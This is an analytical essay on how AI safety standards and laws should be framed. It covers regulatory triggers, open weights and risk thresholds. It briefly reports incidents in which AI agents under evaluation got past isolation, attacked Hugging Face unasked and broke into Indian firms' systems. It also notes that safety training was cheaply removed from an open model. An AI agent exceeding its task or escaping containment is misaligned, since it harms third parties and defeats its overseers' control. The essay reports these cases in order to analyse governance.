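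They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. Email scanners already catch phishing emails, whether a person or an AI wrote them. A company that hosts a model can review hundreds of requests from one account, which reveals far more than a single request does. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They say people keep looking for safety in the model because it would be convenient. A company could certify a model once, and everyone would know whom to blame if the guarantee failed.

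In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either don't help. Some abilities, such as Astra's skill at cyberattack, are also dangerous in almost any setting where people are likely to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor reported in 2024 that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection compared with what attackers already had, but that finding is hard to extend to a model like Astra. Their argument about biology also weakens as models become more useful for the hard parts, such as growing cultures without killing them.

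The incidents of 2026 fit neither view neatly. In AISI's simulated trials, Astra carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks far more often than an earlier OpenAI model, and the setting doesn't easily explain a difference between models. But OpenAI did change the setting when it cut off live internet access during training. Narayanan and Kapoor were also writing mainly about misuse, whereas nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face.

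Their argument holds up well for harms that depend on what a person does with an innocent-looking output, because testing the model alone will either miss those harms or block much legitimate work. It holds up less well for abilities that are harmful in most settings. It is also hard to apply to open weights, because other people choose the setting once a developer has published them.

### Saying what would count as unsafe

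Even if a developer specifies the setting, someone still has to say what failure in it would look like. Manheim argues in *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* that calling a system safe makes no sense until someone has done this.

Manheim gives the example of a metal rod, which might be rated for a certain load, over a certain time, within a range of temperatures. An inspector can load the rod and see whether it stays within its limits. The test is informative because the rod could fail it. Manheim writes that nobody has anything like a specification of what language models must and must not do, or of where people must not use them. He concludes that checking such a model's safety is "meaningless", and that a model is unsafe if it is released without a clear statement of its safe uses, backed by a test against a relevant standard.

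Several readers objected. One imagined using the same rod in a car twice, once with a safety standard for it and once without. The car is equally safe both times, though it would be foolish to use the rod without the standard. Another pointed out that no standard exists for grizzly bears, yet people can talk sensibly about when a bear is safe. A third argued that when skilled testers try to make a model do something dangerous and fail, their failure is some evidence that the model is safe, whether or not a standard exists. Also, if "safe" only meant "meets the standard", nobody could complain that a standard was too weak.

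Manheim conceded that some things are safe or unsafe regardless of what anyone knows about them. He narrowed his claim to say that nobody can claim a system is safe in a specific way unless someone can say how it might be unsafe in that way. He was criticizing companies that call a model safe without having said what they would call unsafe.

The objections do not refute the narrower claim, which concerns what a company is entitled to say, not the rod's strength. The claim also matters for regulation. In comments to the NTIA, a US government agency, the security firm Trail of Bits wrote that without legal standards, accountability practices can only assess claims that someone has already specified. An assessor cannot check "Our model is safe," but could check a claim specific enough to turn out false, such as "Biologists who spend 200 hours trying will not get working instructions for any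 of these twelve pathogens."

### Which harms belong on the list

Manheim's claim requires a list of specific ways a system can be unsafe, and people disagree about how long that list should be. In *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, a July preprint, Maynard (2026) traces how OpenAI's treatment of one risk, persuasion, changed. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy, with its own scale from low to critical. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, in a new version meant to prevent severe harm, which it defined as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit and left it to usage policies and misuse investigations, without published thresholds. In May 2026 OpenAI included much the same risk, now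 called "harmful manipulation", in a document it produced in response to Californian and European law.

Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown. Regulators had started to influence the list of risks. He calls risks that companies drop or never take up "orphan risks", and the gap between a company's list and the regulators' list the "safety differential". After comparing documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, he identifies four filters that determine which risks stay on a company's list: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost.

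It is easier to tell from documents that a risk disappeared than why it did, so the four filters are partly Maynard's interpretation. Google DeepMind's framework included harmful manipulation in 2025, so the filters don't remove such risks everywhere. Maynard also reworked the paper from a draft by Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, one of the companies he was studying.

The severity filter sets a much higher threshold than the scale Khlaaf uses. On that scale, adapted partly from an American military standard, a single death counts as catastrophic, while OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands.

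Other lists of risks are much longer. Centre for Future Generations' *We have no Science of safe AI* describes an expert consensus report that puts bias and discrimination under malfunctions, and labour market disruption under systemic risks. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by an international group led from Beijing and Cambridge, has five areas of risk. Three of them have already caused considerable harm: misuse and crime, damage to the reliability of information, and failures in critical systems. The fourth, effects on jobs and education, is building up gradually. The fifth, catastrophic risk, could have far-reaching consequences, but its triggers are poorly understood. A standard that covered only catastrophe would therefore leave out much of the harm people already suffer.

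Supporters of a short list can reply that a safety standard needs something to test, and that a list of every harm would draw attention away from the irreversible ones. That reply works better for some harms than for others. Discrimination fits the engineers' routine quite well. Khlaaf's worked example is a skin cancer classifier that misses cancers on darker skin because its training data underrepresented those patients. The classifier has a fixed use and a recognisable failure, and a hospital could measure how often that failure happens. Khlaaf rates the hazard as critical and probable.

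Tests before release can't reveal how many jobs a model will displace. A model that replaces a translator is working as intended, and the number of translators who lose their jobs depends on employers. A short test would also miss dependence on AI, where people can no longer manage without it, because this may take months or years to show. These limits are a reason to use other tools for such harms, not to dismiss them. The World Internet Conference report recommends matching the response to the harm: quick containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast, continued monitoring and early adjustment for those that build up slowly, and tests and thresholds before deployment where damage may be widespread and hard to reverse. A standard based on this approach could require error rates for different groups of patients and long-term studies of users, without subjecting either problem to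 the thresholds used for risks such as pathogens.

### Dealing with risks nobody has listed

A list of risks, however long, will omit those nobody has thought of. Engineers have several ways to protect people from such risks, some of which require more foresight than others.

Khlaaf proposes restricting use to conditions that someone has assessed. The proposal borrows the operational design domain from self-driving cars, which describes the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets in snow. Aviation regulators similarly approve a particular design against particular requirements, rather than certifying vehicles in general. Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of an AI system. Assessors would work through combinations of the application, the people involved, the system's points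 of contact with the world, the groups it might treat unfairly and the assets at stake. They would rate each hazard, add safeguards, and repeat until no undesirable risk remained.

Assessing a system for a defined set of conditions suits a hospital that buys a model for one purpose, but it assumes that people can describe those conditions and keep the system inside them. Ryan and McDermid (2024) point out in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that such descriptions depend on human understanding of how conditions vary, so they may omit conditions that nobody understands. Khlaaf's sample list has 17 fields of application, from conservation to defence, and a general model might need many assessments within each. Khlaaf also leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of a hazard. The limits are also hard to enforce. A scammer will ignore the approved uses, and the agents that attacked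 Hugging Face got past isolation that OpenAI thought it had put in place.

A developer can also search for hazards, as the brake engineers did with guidewords. AI companies rely on red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The method depends on searchers having enough imagination, time and access to find the important hazards, and wanting to find them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers searching their own models have that motivation. A company that builds the best possible hacking system around its own model may discover a danger it can't remove, and would then have to admit to releasing the model despite knowing about it. They want outside teams to lead the work and treat it as early warning, so that others can prepare defences. Even when a good search finds no hazards, that is only weak evidence that none exist, as the later discussion of testing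 explains.

Safety margins require less imagination. If a steel rod breaks at 1,000 kilograms, a careful engineer might allow only 250, to allow for unseen flaws in the steel. This method depends on danger rising without sudden jumps, along a scale people can measure. An AI developer could add safeguards well before tests show a dangerous ability, as Anthropic does with its early-warning threshold, but nobody knows how large the margin should be. The rate of unrequested attacks more than quadrupled between the two OpenAI models in AISI's trials. If a margin is smaller than the jump from one model to the next, it gives no warning. Setting a margin for one ability also doesn't protect against a danger that nobody is measuring.

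With staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group and widens access if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI's separate reviews for research, internal use and external use apply the same idea inside a company. Staging assumes that early users resemble later ones, that harms appear quickly, and that the developer can go back a stage. A small trial can easily miss rare harms. If something goes wrong once in 100,000 conversations, a trial of 10,000 has about a one in ten chance of revealing it, but it will happen about 1,000 times in 100 million conversations after release. Staging also misses slow harms such as dependence, and a malicious user can behave well until access widens.

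The remaining approach, limiting what nobody can undo, requires the least knowledge of what will go wrong. Where consequences might be widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference report recommends that people remain able to take over from the system, reduce its functions, return it to an earlier version or shut it down. This assumes that someone will notice the problem in time and that the controls will work. Anthropic was able to stop its misconfigured evaluations, but only after malicious software had run outside the company. Shutdown also gets harder as people come to rely on a model, because switching it off in a busy hospital, for example, would itself cause harm. A strict rule against irreversible steps would also prohibit the open release of model weights, and people would lose the benefits of using them.

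## Which systems, companies and stages a standard covers

Lawmakers have to decide whom the rules cover before any of these protections can bind a developer. They have to choose what kind of thing to regulate, which things of that kind to include, when the duties begin, and whether publishing a model's weights changes those duties.

### Models, systems and companies

A rule can apply to a model, a system or a company. A model is a set of trained weights. A system is one or more models plus the software, tools and permissions that let them do a job. One model may be part of thousands of systems. A company decides what happens to the models and systems it controls.

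Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for regulating large AI developers as companies, much as the United States regulates banks and insurers. Drug regulators can approve one product at a time because a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They think AI is more like banking, where a failure in a company's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight.

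Rules about models are hard to apply because developers constantly adjust weights, combine models and change the software around them, which makes it unclear what counts as a new model. Such rules can also miss dangerous combinations. A developer might have a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge about pathogens and a much weaker model that has it. Each could pass a test alone, yet the two could be dangerous together. Some risks don't come from a model's properties, as when a spy steals a training method or a company quietly abolishes its safety committee. Under a rule about companies, a developer could report regularly on major new abilities in anything it is training, storing or deploying, and nobody would have to define a new model.

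Ball and Ramakrishnan are also wary of regulating systems by their use. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected access to jobs, loans and other services. They argue that an employer might have had to write both before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Users can also do little about a model that learned during training to deceive people. These are good reasons not to rely on use-based rules for frontier AI, but they matter less for narrow systems, which Ball and Ramakrishnan leave aside. For example, a hospital's skin cancer classifier needs testing on that hospital's patients, whoever built it.

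Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) similarly say in *Frontier AI Auditing* that audits should cover a developer's information security and safety decisions as well as its products. Ball and Ramakrishnan are among that paper's many contributors, so it is not independent support.

One objection to regulating companies that spend above a threshold is that a developer could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under it. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking regulators already handle this by looking at who controls the subsidiaries, and that so few companies build frontier AI that evasion would be obvious. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" to the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to small developers.

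### Deciding which developers to include

Suppose a company with 40 employees trains a general-purpose model called Lantern, using 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Over three years the company spends $60 million on AI and earns $12 million. Lantern performs about as well as the best models of eight months ago, and customers let it repair security flaws on their live servers without supervision. Whether a standard covers Lantern depends on the trigger, the test that brings a developer or system under the rules.

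**Training compute** is the number of operations that go into training a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. American proposals have tended to use 10²⁶. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that these thresholds were appealing because larger training runs needed more chips and energy, which were scarce and which regulators could track, and because the size of a run roughly predicted the model's capabilities. A developer can also estimate training compute before training starts.

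Lantern is below both thresholds. The EU might still be able to cover it, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, as the Center for Data Innovation points out. A real model, OpenAI's o1-mini, showed the same gap in 2024. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that year. Models like o1-mini do better when they use more computing power to answer each question, and a count of training operations doesn't include that computing power.

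People can also disagree about which operations to count. Suppose a developer's main run takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and a crash forces the developer to repeat a fifth of the work. The total exceeds the American threshold only if the repeated work counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether computing power used to generate training data also counts.

**Revenue and spending** are easier for officials to follow. The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill that was awaiting a committee hearing in September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. It has three tiers, and each adds to the duties of the one below:

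| Tier | Training compute | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Over 10²⁶ operations | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

The financial thresholds only distinguish among developers that have already crossed the compute threshold, so Lantern's developer would have no obligations. Illinois's SB 315 probably wouldn't cover it either. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that an earlier federal draft and the California, New York and Illinois measures define a large frontier developer in largely the same way. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger drops the compute threshold and covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research. Lantern's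 developer spends far less than that.

Leaving out small companies is deliberate. In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin says that tying coverage to research spending lets smaller innovators build technology without needless federal red tape. Leaving them out also keeps a small regulator from spreading its staff across hundreds of companies. But the House bill lets the regulator only raise the thresholds. If better methods allow developers to build dangerous models with less computing power, the compute threshold may need to be lowered, which would require Congress to pass a new law. The European Commission can amend its thresholds without new legislation.

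A trigger based on **relative performance** does cover Lantern. Brundage and colleagues count general-purpose AI as frontier AI if it trails the best by a year or less, and Lantern trails by eight months, so it qualifies regardless of what it cost to build. But nobody can apply this trigger with confidence until the model exists, and somebody has to choose the tests. The best model may also be one that a competitor hasn't released or described. Five months later, if the leaders keep improving, Lantern will be 13 months behind and no longer count as frontier AI, even though it will be just as good at finding security flaws. Its lower rank is reassuring only if the people defending those servers have improved in the meantime.

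The trigger could instead be a dangerous ability, such as a model's skill at deceiving its developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would reward developers for not checking whether their models have such abilities.

**Risk scoring** starts from what a system does and where. On November 4, 2026, CERT-In, India's national cybersecurity agency, published guidelines that rate AI systems on eight factors, each from one to four. Legal 500's *CERT-In's AI Security Auditing Guidelines* (2026) lists among them the seriousness of possible harm, autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, the scale of impact, exposure, reversibility, and how well anyone can assess the system. The combined score puts the system in one of four tiers:

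| Tier | Main checks |
|---|---|
| 1, Low | Self-assessment or basic internal review |
| 2, Moderate | Independent audit at least once a year |
| 3, High | Fuller risk assessment, independent audit and security testing |
| 4, Critical | The most intensive checks, including continuous monitoring |

Safeguards don't lower a system's initial score, and missing information doesn't justify a low one, so there is less reason to avoid looking for risks. Some features move a system into a higher tier regardless of its total score. One is privileged access to live servers, so an Indian bank that lets Lantern repair its computers would have to treat it as a higher-risk system, while a school that uses Lantern to draft newsletters might rate it low. The two highest tiers make no allowance for small developers, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk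 framework*.

The weak point is that an organisation scores its own systems first. An auditor's higher rating prevails, but an outside auditor may never see a system that its owner rates low, as The Quint's *CERT-In's AI Audit Rules Need Teeth* points out. The guidelines legally bind only the auditors on CERT-In's approved list, not the companies that build AI, according to Mint's *Centre issues transparency, safety guidelines for AI*.

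Only relative performance and risk scoring catch Lantern reliably, and both work best once the model exists, but compute is still useful before then. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) suggests treating compute as a floor, so that any model trained with a lot of it falls under stricter rules, while models trained with less can still be added. A law like this could cover the largest models from the first day of training and add models that are cheaper to train, like Lantern, when tests show what they can do.

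### Training, testing and internal use

The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, as Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* records. Such exemptions let researchers experiment freely. But the attack on Hugging Face came from agents in a test, which casts doubt on the assumption that an unreleased model can't hurt outsiders.

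In October, India's CERT-In disclosed similar incidents, in which AI agents under evaluation had exceeded their tasks and got into Indian computer systems. The models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *CERT-In sets six-hour reporting deadline for AI security incidents*. One agent, doing research with information from an American company, reached sensitive data at a Noida firm that had once worked for that company. Another found passwords that an Indian business had stored in plain text. The Quint reports that none of the victims noticed and that the developers disclosed the intrusions. A duty that begins at release does not cover a developer's conduct during tests like these.

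**Training.** A model's dangerous tendencies are likely to form during training, when they are hardest to measure, and thieves can copy the model's weights as soon as the weights exist. Amodei would require a risk assessment when training starts. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company becomes a frontier developer once it begins training a model above the compute threshold. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing and storing a model.

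**Testing.** The FRONTIER Act requires a public report on a model's abilities and risks before or at deployment. Giving the model to outsiders mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment. This exemption is sensible because a developer would otherwise have to publish its findings before outsiders could contribute to them. But it also means the report can't be used to check whether a test is safe to run. The House of Commons business committee lists containment during testing as a gap. A rule to fill it might require a developer to show, before a test starts, that the agents cannot reach anyone else's network.

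**Internal deployment.** A company might use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets, watch for intruders or write the code for its successor. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a misaligned model in one of these roles could pass its faults on to other models or weaken the company's security. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether to use a model internally. They would also have to report catastrophic risks from that use, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Amodei's waiting period also applies here, because it delays the use of a new model to build the next one.

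Developers run a great many experiments at these stages, most of them harmless, and if a standard required a report on each, the few that matter would be hard to find. It is more practical to attach duties to a handful of decisions, such as starting a very large training run, giving a model access to the internet, or letting it work on the company's own code. The standard would still rely on the company to recognise when it has made one of those decisions.

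### Releasing the weights

A developer that hosts a model on its own computers can watch how people use it, block an account, repair a safeguard or switch the model off. Toh and Jain explain that a developer that publishes the weights loses all these powers over every copy. Anyone with a copy can alter it, connect it to new tools and pass it on, possibly without the developer ever knowing.

The safeguards inside the model are also easy to remove. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for less than $200 in computing costs. A safety test of the original model is therefore weak evidence about the altered versions that people may use. Customers can also remove safeguards from some hosted models by using the host's retraining service, but the host can detect this and cut off their access.

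This changes what evidence a developer should have to provide before release. A developer that hosts its model can rely partly on filters and monitoring, and can fix some mistakes later. Before releasing open weights, it needs to test roughly the most dangerous version a capable outsider could make, with the refusals trained out and new tools attached. Toh and Jain call for checking whether safeguards survive deliberate retraining. A clean record as a hosted model is only weak evidence, because the host's monitoring may have prevented misuse. The developer also needs a wider margin for error, since people may still be finding new uses for the weights years later.

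The FRONTIER Act partly does this. It lists releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification when the change calls for a new risk assessment, so a developer that already hosts a model would have to publish a new report. Another bill from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut down covered systems, according to Benedetto and Lewis (2026) in *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*. Applying that duty to open models would amount to a ban on releasing them, because developers can't shut down copies on other people's computers.

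People would lose a lot if open weights were banned. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient records to another company. Speakers of a language that large developers neglect can adapt a model themselves, and researchers can inspect it without asking permission. Open release also makes people less dependent on a few companies. Toh and Jain accept these benefits and would keep weights open for less capable models, but not for frontier models. They also note that a 2024 US government report found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, though it recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act if the evidence changed.

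The danger a release adds depends partly on what people can already download. If equally capable weights are public, another set may add little, and demanding exceptional evidence from the second developer would mostly protect the first from competition. The developer of the first model with a new dangerous ability can't point to an equivalent that is already public, so it should have to provide the most evidence.

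## How much risk is acceptable, and who decides

Even with excellent evidence about an AI model, no one can judge whether to release it until someone has decided how much risk is acceptable. Other industries made that decision decades ago, often by setting a numerical limit. AI developers mostly haven't made it, and the arguments against a numerical limit are stronger for AI than for nuclear reactors or aircraft.

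### Limits in other industries

The best-known figure in American nuclear safety is one in 10,000, the yearly chance of severe damage to a reactor's core. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses it as a benchmark, not a legal limit. *Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective to a Fundamental Commission Safety Goal* (Callan, 1997) explains to the commissioners how it arose. The NRC's main goals, from 1986, concern health. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of dying promptly from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For example, if other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, the plant may add one death per two million people a year. A matching goal covers cancer.

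The commission approved the core damage figure in 1990 as a subsidiary benchmark. Core damage is easier to estimate than deaths, because an estimate of deaths also has to cover what happens after the core melts. Some plants that meet the health goals would fail the benchmark. Neither measure covers contaminated land, which Callan noted can be a major effect of an accident like Chernobyl. NRC staff also tried to define a large release of radioactive material that should happen no more than once in a million reactor-years. They gave up in 1993 because they couldn't do it without making the rule much stricter than the health goals.

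The FAA, the American aviation regulator, says in its guidance *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) that catastrophic failures in aircraft should be "extremely improbable". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the figure as one in a billion per flight hour. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, engineers reach this figure by starting from a goal of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours from all of an aircraft's systems. They assume that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could kill people, and give each a hundredth of the total. The FAA also requires designers to make sure that an aircraft can still fly and land safely after any single failure.

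British regulators use two limits for risk. In the nuclear industry, as Koessler and colleagues report, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For example, an operator at one in 100,000 still has to fit a better valve if the valve is cheap and noticeably reduces the risk. The approach grew out of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Critics call it vague and say it encourages excessive caution.

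AI developers can't simply copy another industry's risk limit, because these limits vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million, in a British rule on transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion, in a Swiss rule on fixed installations and tunnels. Few regulators seem to have weighed costs and benefits systematically. Most borrowed a figure from another industry or country.

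Nuclear regulators are still changing their approach. The NRC's 2026 licensing rule lets reactor developers use risk metrics tailored to their designs, according to the American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule Overview and Implications*. The NRC also changed a proposal on health objectives before finalizing the rule, as the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reports.

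### A risk threshold for AI

Koessler and colleagues at GovAI want AI developers and regulators to set risk thresholds, which are limits on how likely a harm of a given severity may be. One might read: "Releasing this model must not raise the chance that criminals cause over $1 billion of damage with it in the next 12 months by more than 0.1 percentage points."

Each part of that sentence is a choice. A twelve-month period suits a company's planning cycle but leaves out an attack by a terrorist group that needs three years to build a weapon. A limit on harm in one country makes little sense for a service that people use everywhere. Someone also has to decide which effects count. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a threshold might include attacks by malicious users and leave out job losses caused by AI.

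The risk limit also depends on how many dangers it covers. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers in a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all the dangers together, close to the earlier total of 90.

A developer can use a risk threshold directly or indirectly. Direct use works like the British upper limit. The developer estimates the risk from a release, compares it with the threshold, and adds safeguards until the risk is low enough. In indirect use, the developer sets capability thresholds by working out which abilities would push the risk over the limit, then tests the model for those abilities. Koessler and colleagues prefer indirect use for now because tests of ability are more reliable than estimates of harm. In either case, they would not let a risk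 estimate decide a release automatically. An estimate above the threshold might instead oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests.

They give several reasons for writing the risk limit down as a number. A company that has already fixed its limit can't easily decide, after seeing a bad estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along. A common unit, such as expected deaths, also lets a company compare the risks from cyberattacks and pathogens and spend its safety budget where it helps most. Without a common unit, its capability thresholds may allow far more risk in one area than in another. A limit on harm also leaves engineers free to find cheaper or better safeguards.

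In 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* suggested setting risk thresholds in advance. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would be intolerable without safeguards. Under that promise, they could define the point by a model's abilities, as the main frameworks do.

### How small risks add up

Suppose a regulator tolerates a one in 10,000 chance per year that any given model causes a catastrophe, and that 50 such models are in use and fail independently. Each model has a 0.9999 chance of getting through the year without causing a catastrophe, so the chance that all 50 do is 0.9999^50, or about 0.995. That leaves about a 0.5% chance of at least one catastrophe a year, and about 5% over ten years.

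Aviation engineers deal with this by starting from the total acceptable risk and dividing it. If people would accept a risk of one in 10,000 a year from all 50 models together, an equal share for each model is one in 500,000. The regulator then has to decide which models' shares to reduce when a 51st is added.

The assumption that models fail independently is doubtful. Developers use similar training methods and safeguards, so a trick that gets past one company's filters may work on several others, and the same criminals can try every model. This dependence makes catastrophes rarer but larger. If all 50 models always failed together, the chance of a catastrophic year would fall back to one in 10,000, but all 50 would fail in that year.

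Dependence between the estimates is more worrying. If every developer uses the same method, and that method underestimates risks by a factor of ten, the true chance of a catastrophe is about 5% a year and 39% over ten years. Having many developers doesn't help, because they all underestimate the risk.

### Where laws and codes draw the line

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is much higher, starting at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that killed nobody but caused $5 billion in damage would meet the threshold in both state laws but not OpenAI's.

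The two laws define how severe a catastrophe must be, but they don't set an acceptable probability for one. A developer can't tell from SB 53 whether a one in 100 chance of catastrophe is acceptable, or even a one in a million chance.

According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, Measure 4.1 of the EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign to set clear, measurable thresholds of acceptable risk for each systemic risk they identify. They must explain how the thresholds guide their decisions, justify why this keeps people safe, and add a margin for uncertainty and for safeguards that fail. But each company still chooses its own thresholds, and it may never have to state a probability of harm, because the Code lets it define risk tiers by what a model can do.

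The Institute compared this measure with five companies' frameworks from 2025, some of which have since changed. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta mostly described their thresholds in words, and Anthropic said it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for weapons. xAI gave numbers. Its model was to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Anyone with the tests can check those figures, but neither is a level of risk, because a model that answers only one restricted question in 30 may still answer the one a poisoner needs.

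### What 272 experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey published in June 2026, gives some idea of how far present risks might be from what other industries accept. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. According to TechTarget, the organisers came from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, and the experts from 37 countries. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds in late 2025, read one another's reasons and could change their answers.

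Experts in the survey estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by late 2030. A catastrophe meant harm such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. If companies and governments continued as they were, the average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the risks. When the experts assumed "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the average estimate still exceeded 10% for five risks and was at least 5% for all 24.

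| Risk | Present practices | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

These figures are the experts' beliefs and should be read cautiously. Saeri and colleagues chose 10% only as a convenient point of comparison. They described the mitigations in one sentence, so each expert may have imagined different policies. The 18 figures also shouldn't be added together, because a single disaster could fall under several headings.

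The definition of catastrophe also mixes very different losses. It treats $100 billion in losses as equivalent to a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. The threshold in SB 53 works out at $20 million per death or serious injury. Nobody meant either figure as a price, but an expert who was thinking mainly of financial losses may have given a high estimate without expecting anyone to die.

Even so, these estimates are far above other industries' limits. A 21.5% chance over five years is about 4.7% a year. The British rule on dangerous substances treats a yearly chance of 0.01% as unacceptable for an accident that kills 1,000 people. If the experts overestimated the risk by a factor of 100, the actual risk would still exceed that limit. The comparison is loose, since a catastrophe in the survey might involve only financial losses, but it suggests that a rough estimate can be informative when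 it is far from the limit.

### The case against numbers

Rough estimates are much less useful when a risk is close to the acceptable limit. AI developers have few past incidents to learn from, whereas airlines and reactor operators have decades of records on how parts fail. Koessler and colleagues point out that the necessary knowledge is also divided. A company knows what its model can do and how people use it, while a government knows more about which terrorist groups exist and what they can do.

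The available estimates therefore vary widely. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters in tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. They were judging a much worse outcome, such as 800 million deaths, which explains some of the gap with the survey. But the tournament figures themselves differ by a factor of 35. Under a limit of 0.1%, a company could go ahead based on the lowest estimate but not the highest.

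A precise limit can also be so strict that no one can show it has been met. The Dutch nuclear rule that Koessler and colleagues describe allows one accident that kills ten people every 100,000 years. For each tenfold increase in deaths, the accident must be 100 times rarer. Extended to a million deaths, the rule would allow one accident every million billion years. No test of an AI model could distinguish that rate from one accident every million years.

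Nuclear power also shows that a risk estimate can easily be falsely reassuring. The NRC's 1986 policy called for some estimate of analysts' confidence in their results, but Callan reported that staff did not quantify it in practice. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, complained that plant owners calculated their own accident risks without minimum standards. The calculations left out the used fuel stored in pools beside the reactor, and the group considered the results far too optimistic. An AI developer that estimated its own risk would have more freedom than those plant owners, because there is less evidence to contradict it.

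Koessler and colleagues accept that risk estimates are unreliable and that a threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They suggest bringing in outside assessors, having regulators check the estimates, and estimating each step of a risk separately. For a biological attack, different people could estimate how much a model helps with coming up with the idea, getting the material, growing it, preparing it and releasing it. An assessor who sees only one step has less opportunity to steer the total towards approval. Companies and regulators can also collect data on near misses and small harms, so that later estimates draw on evidence as well as opinion.

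The best reply from supporters of numerical risk limits is that developers already accept some level of risk whenever they release a model. Leaving that level unstated doesn't lower it, and makes it harder for anyone else to object. The objections to numerical limits are good reasons not to treat a number as an automatic pass mark, but they don't do much to justify keeping it unstated. A company could publish its risk estimate as a range, say what would change it, and explain what it will do if only the optimistic end is under the limit.

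### Added risk and benefits

Some harms, such as criminals breaking into networks, already happen without AI. For these, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit marginal risk, the increase that AI causes. They would state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

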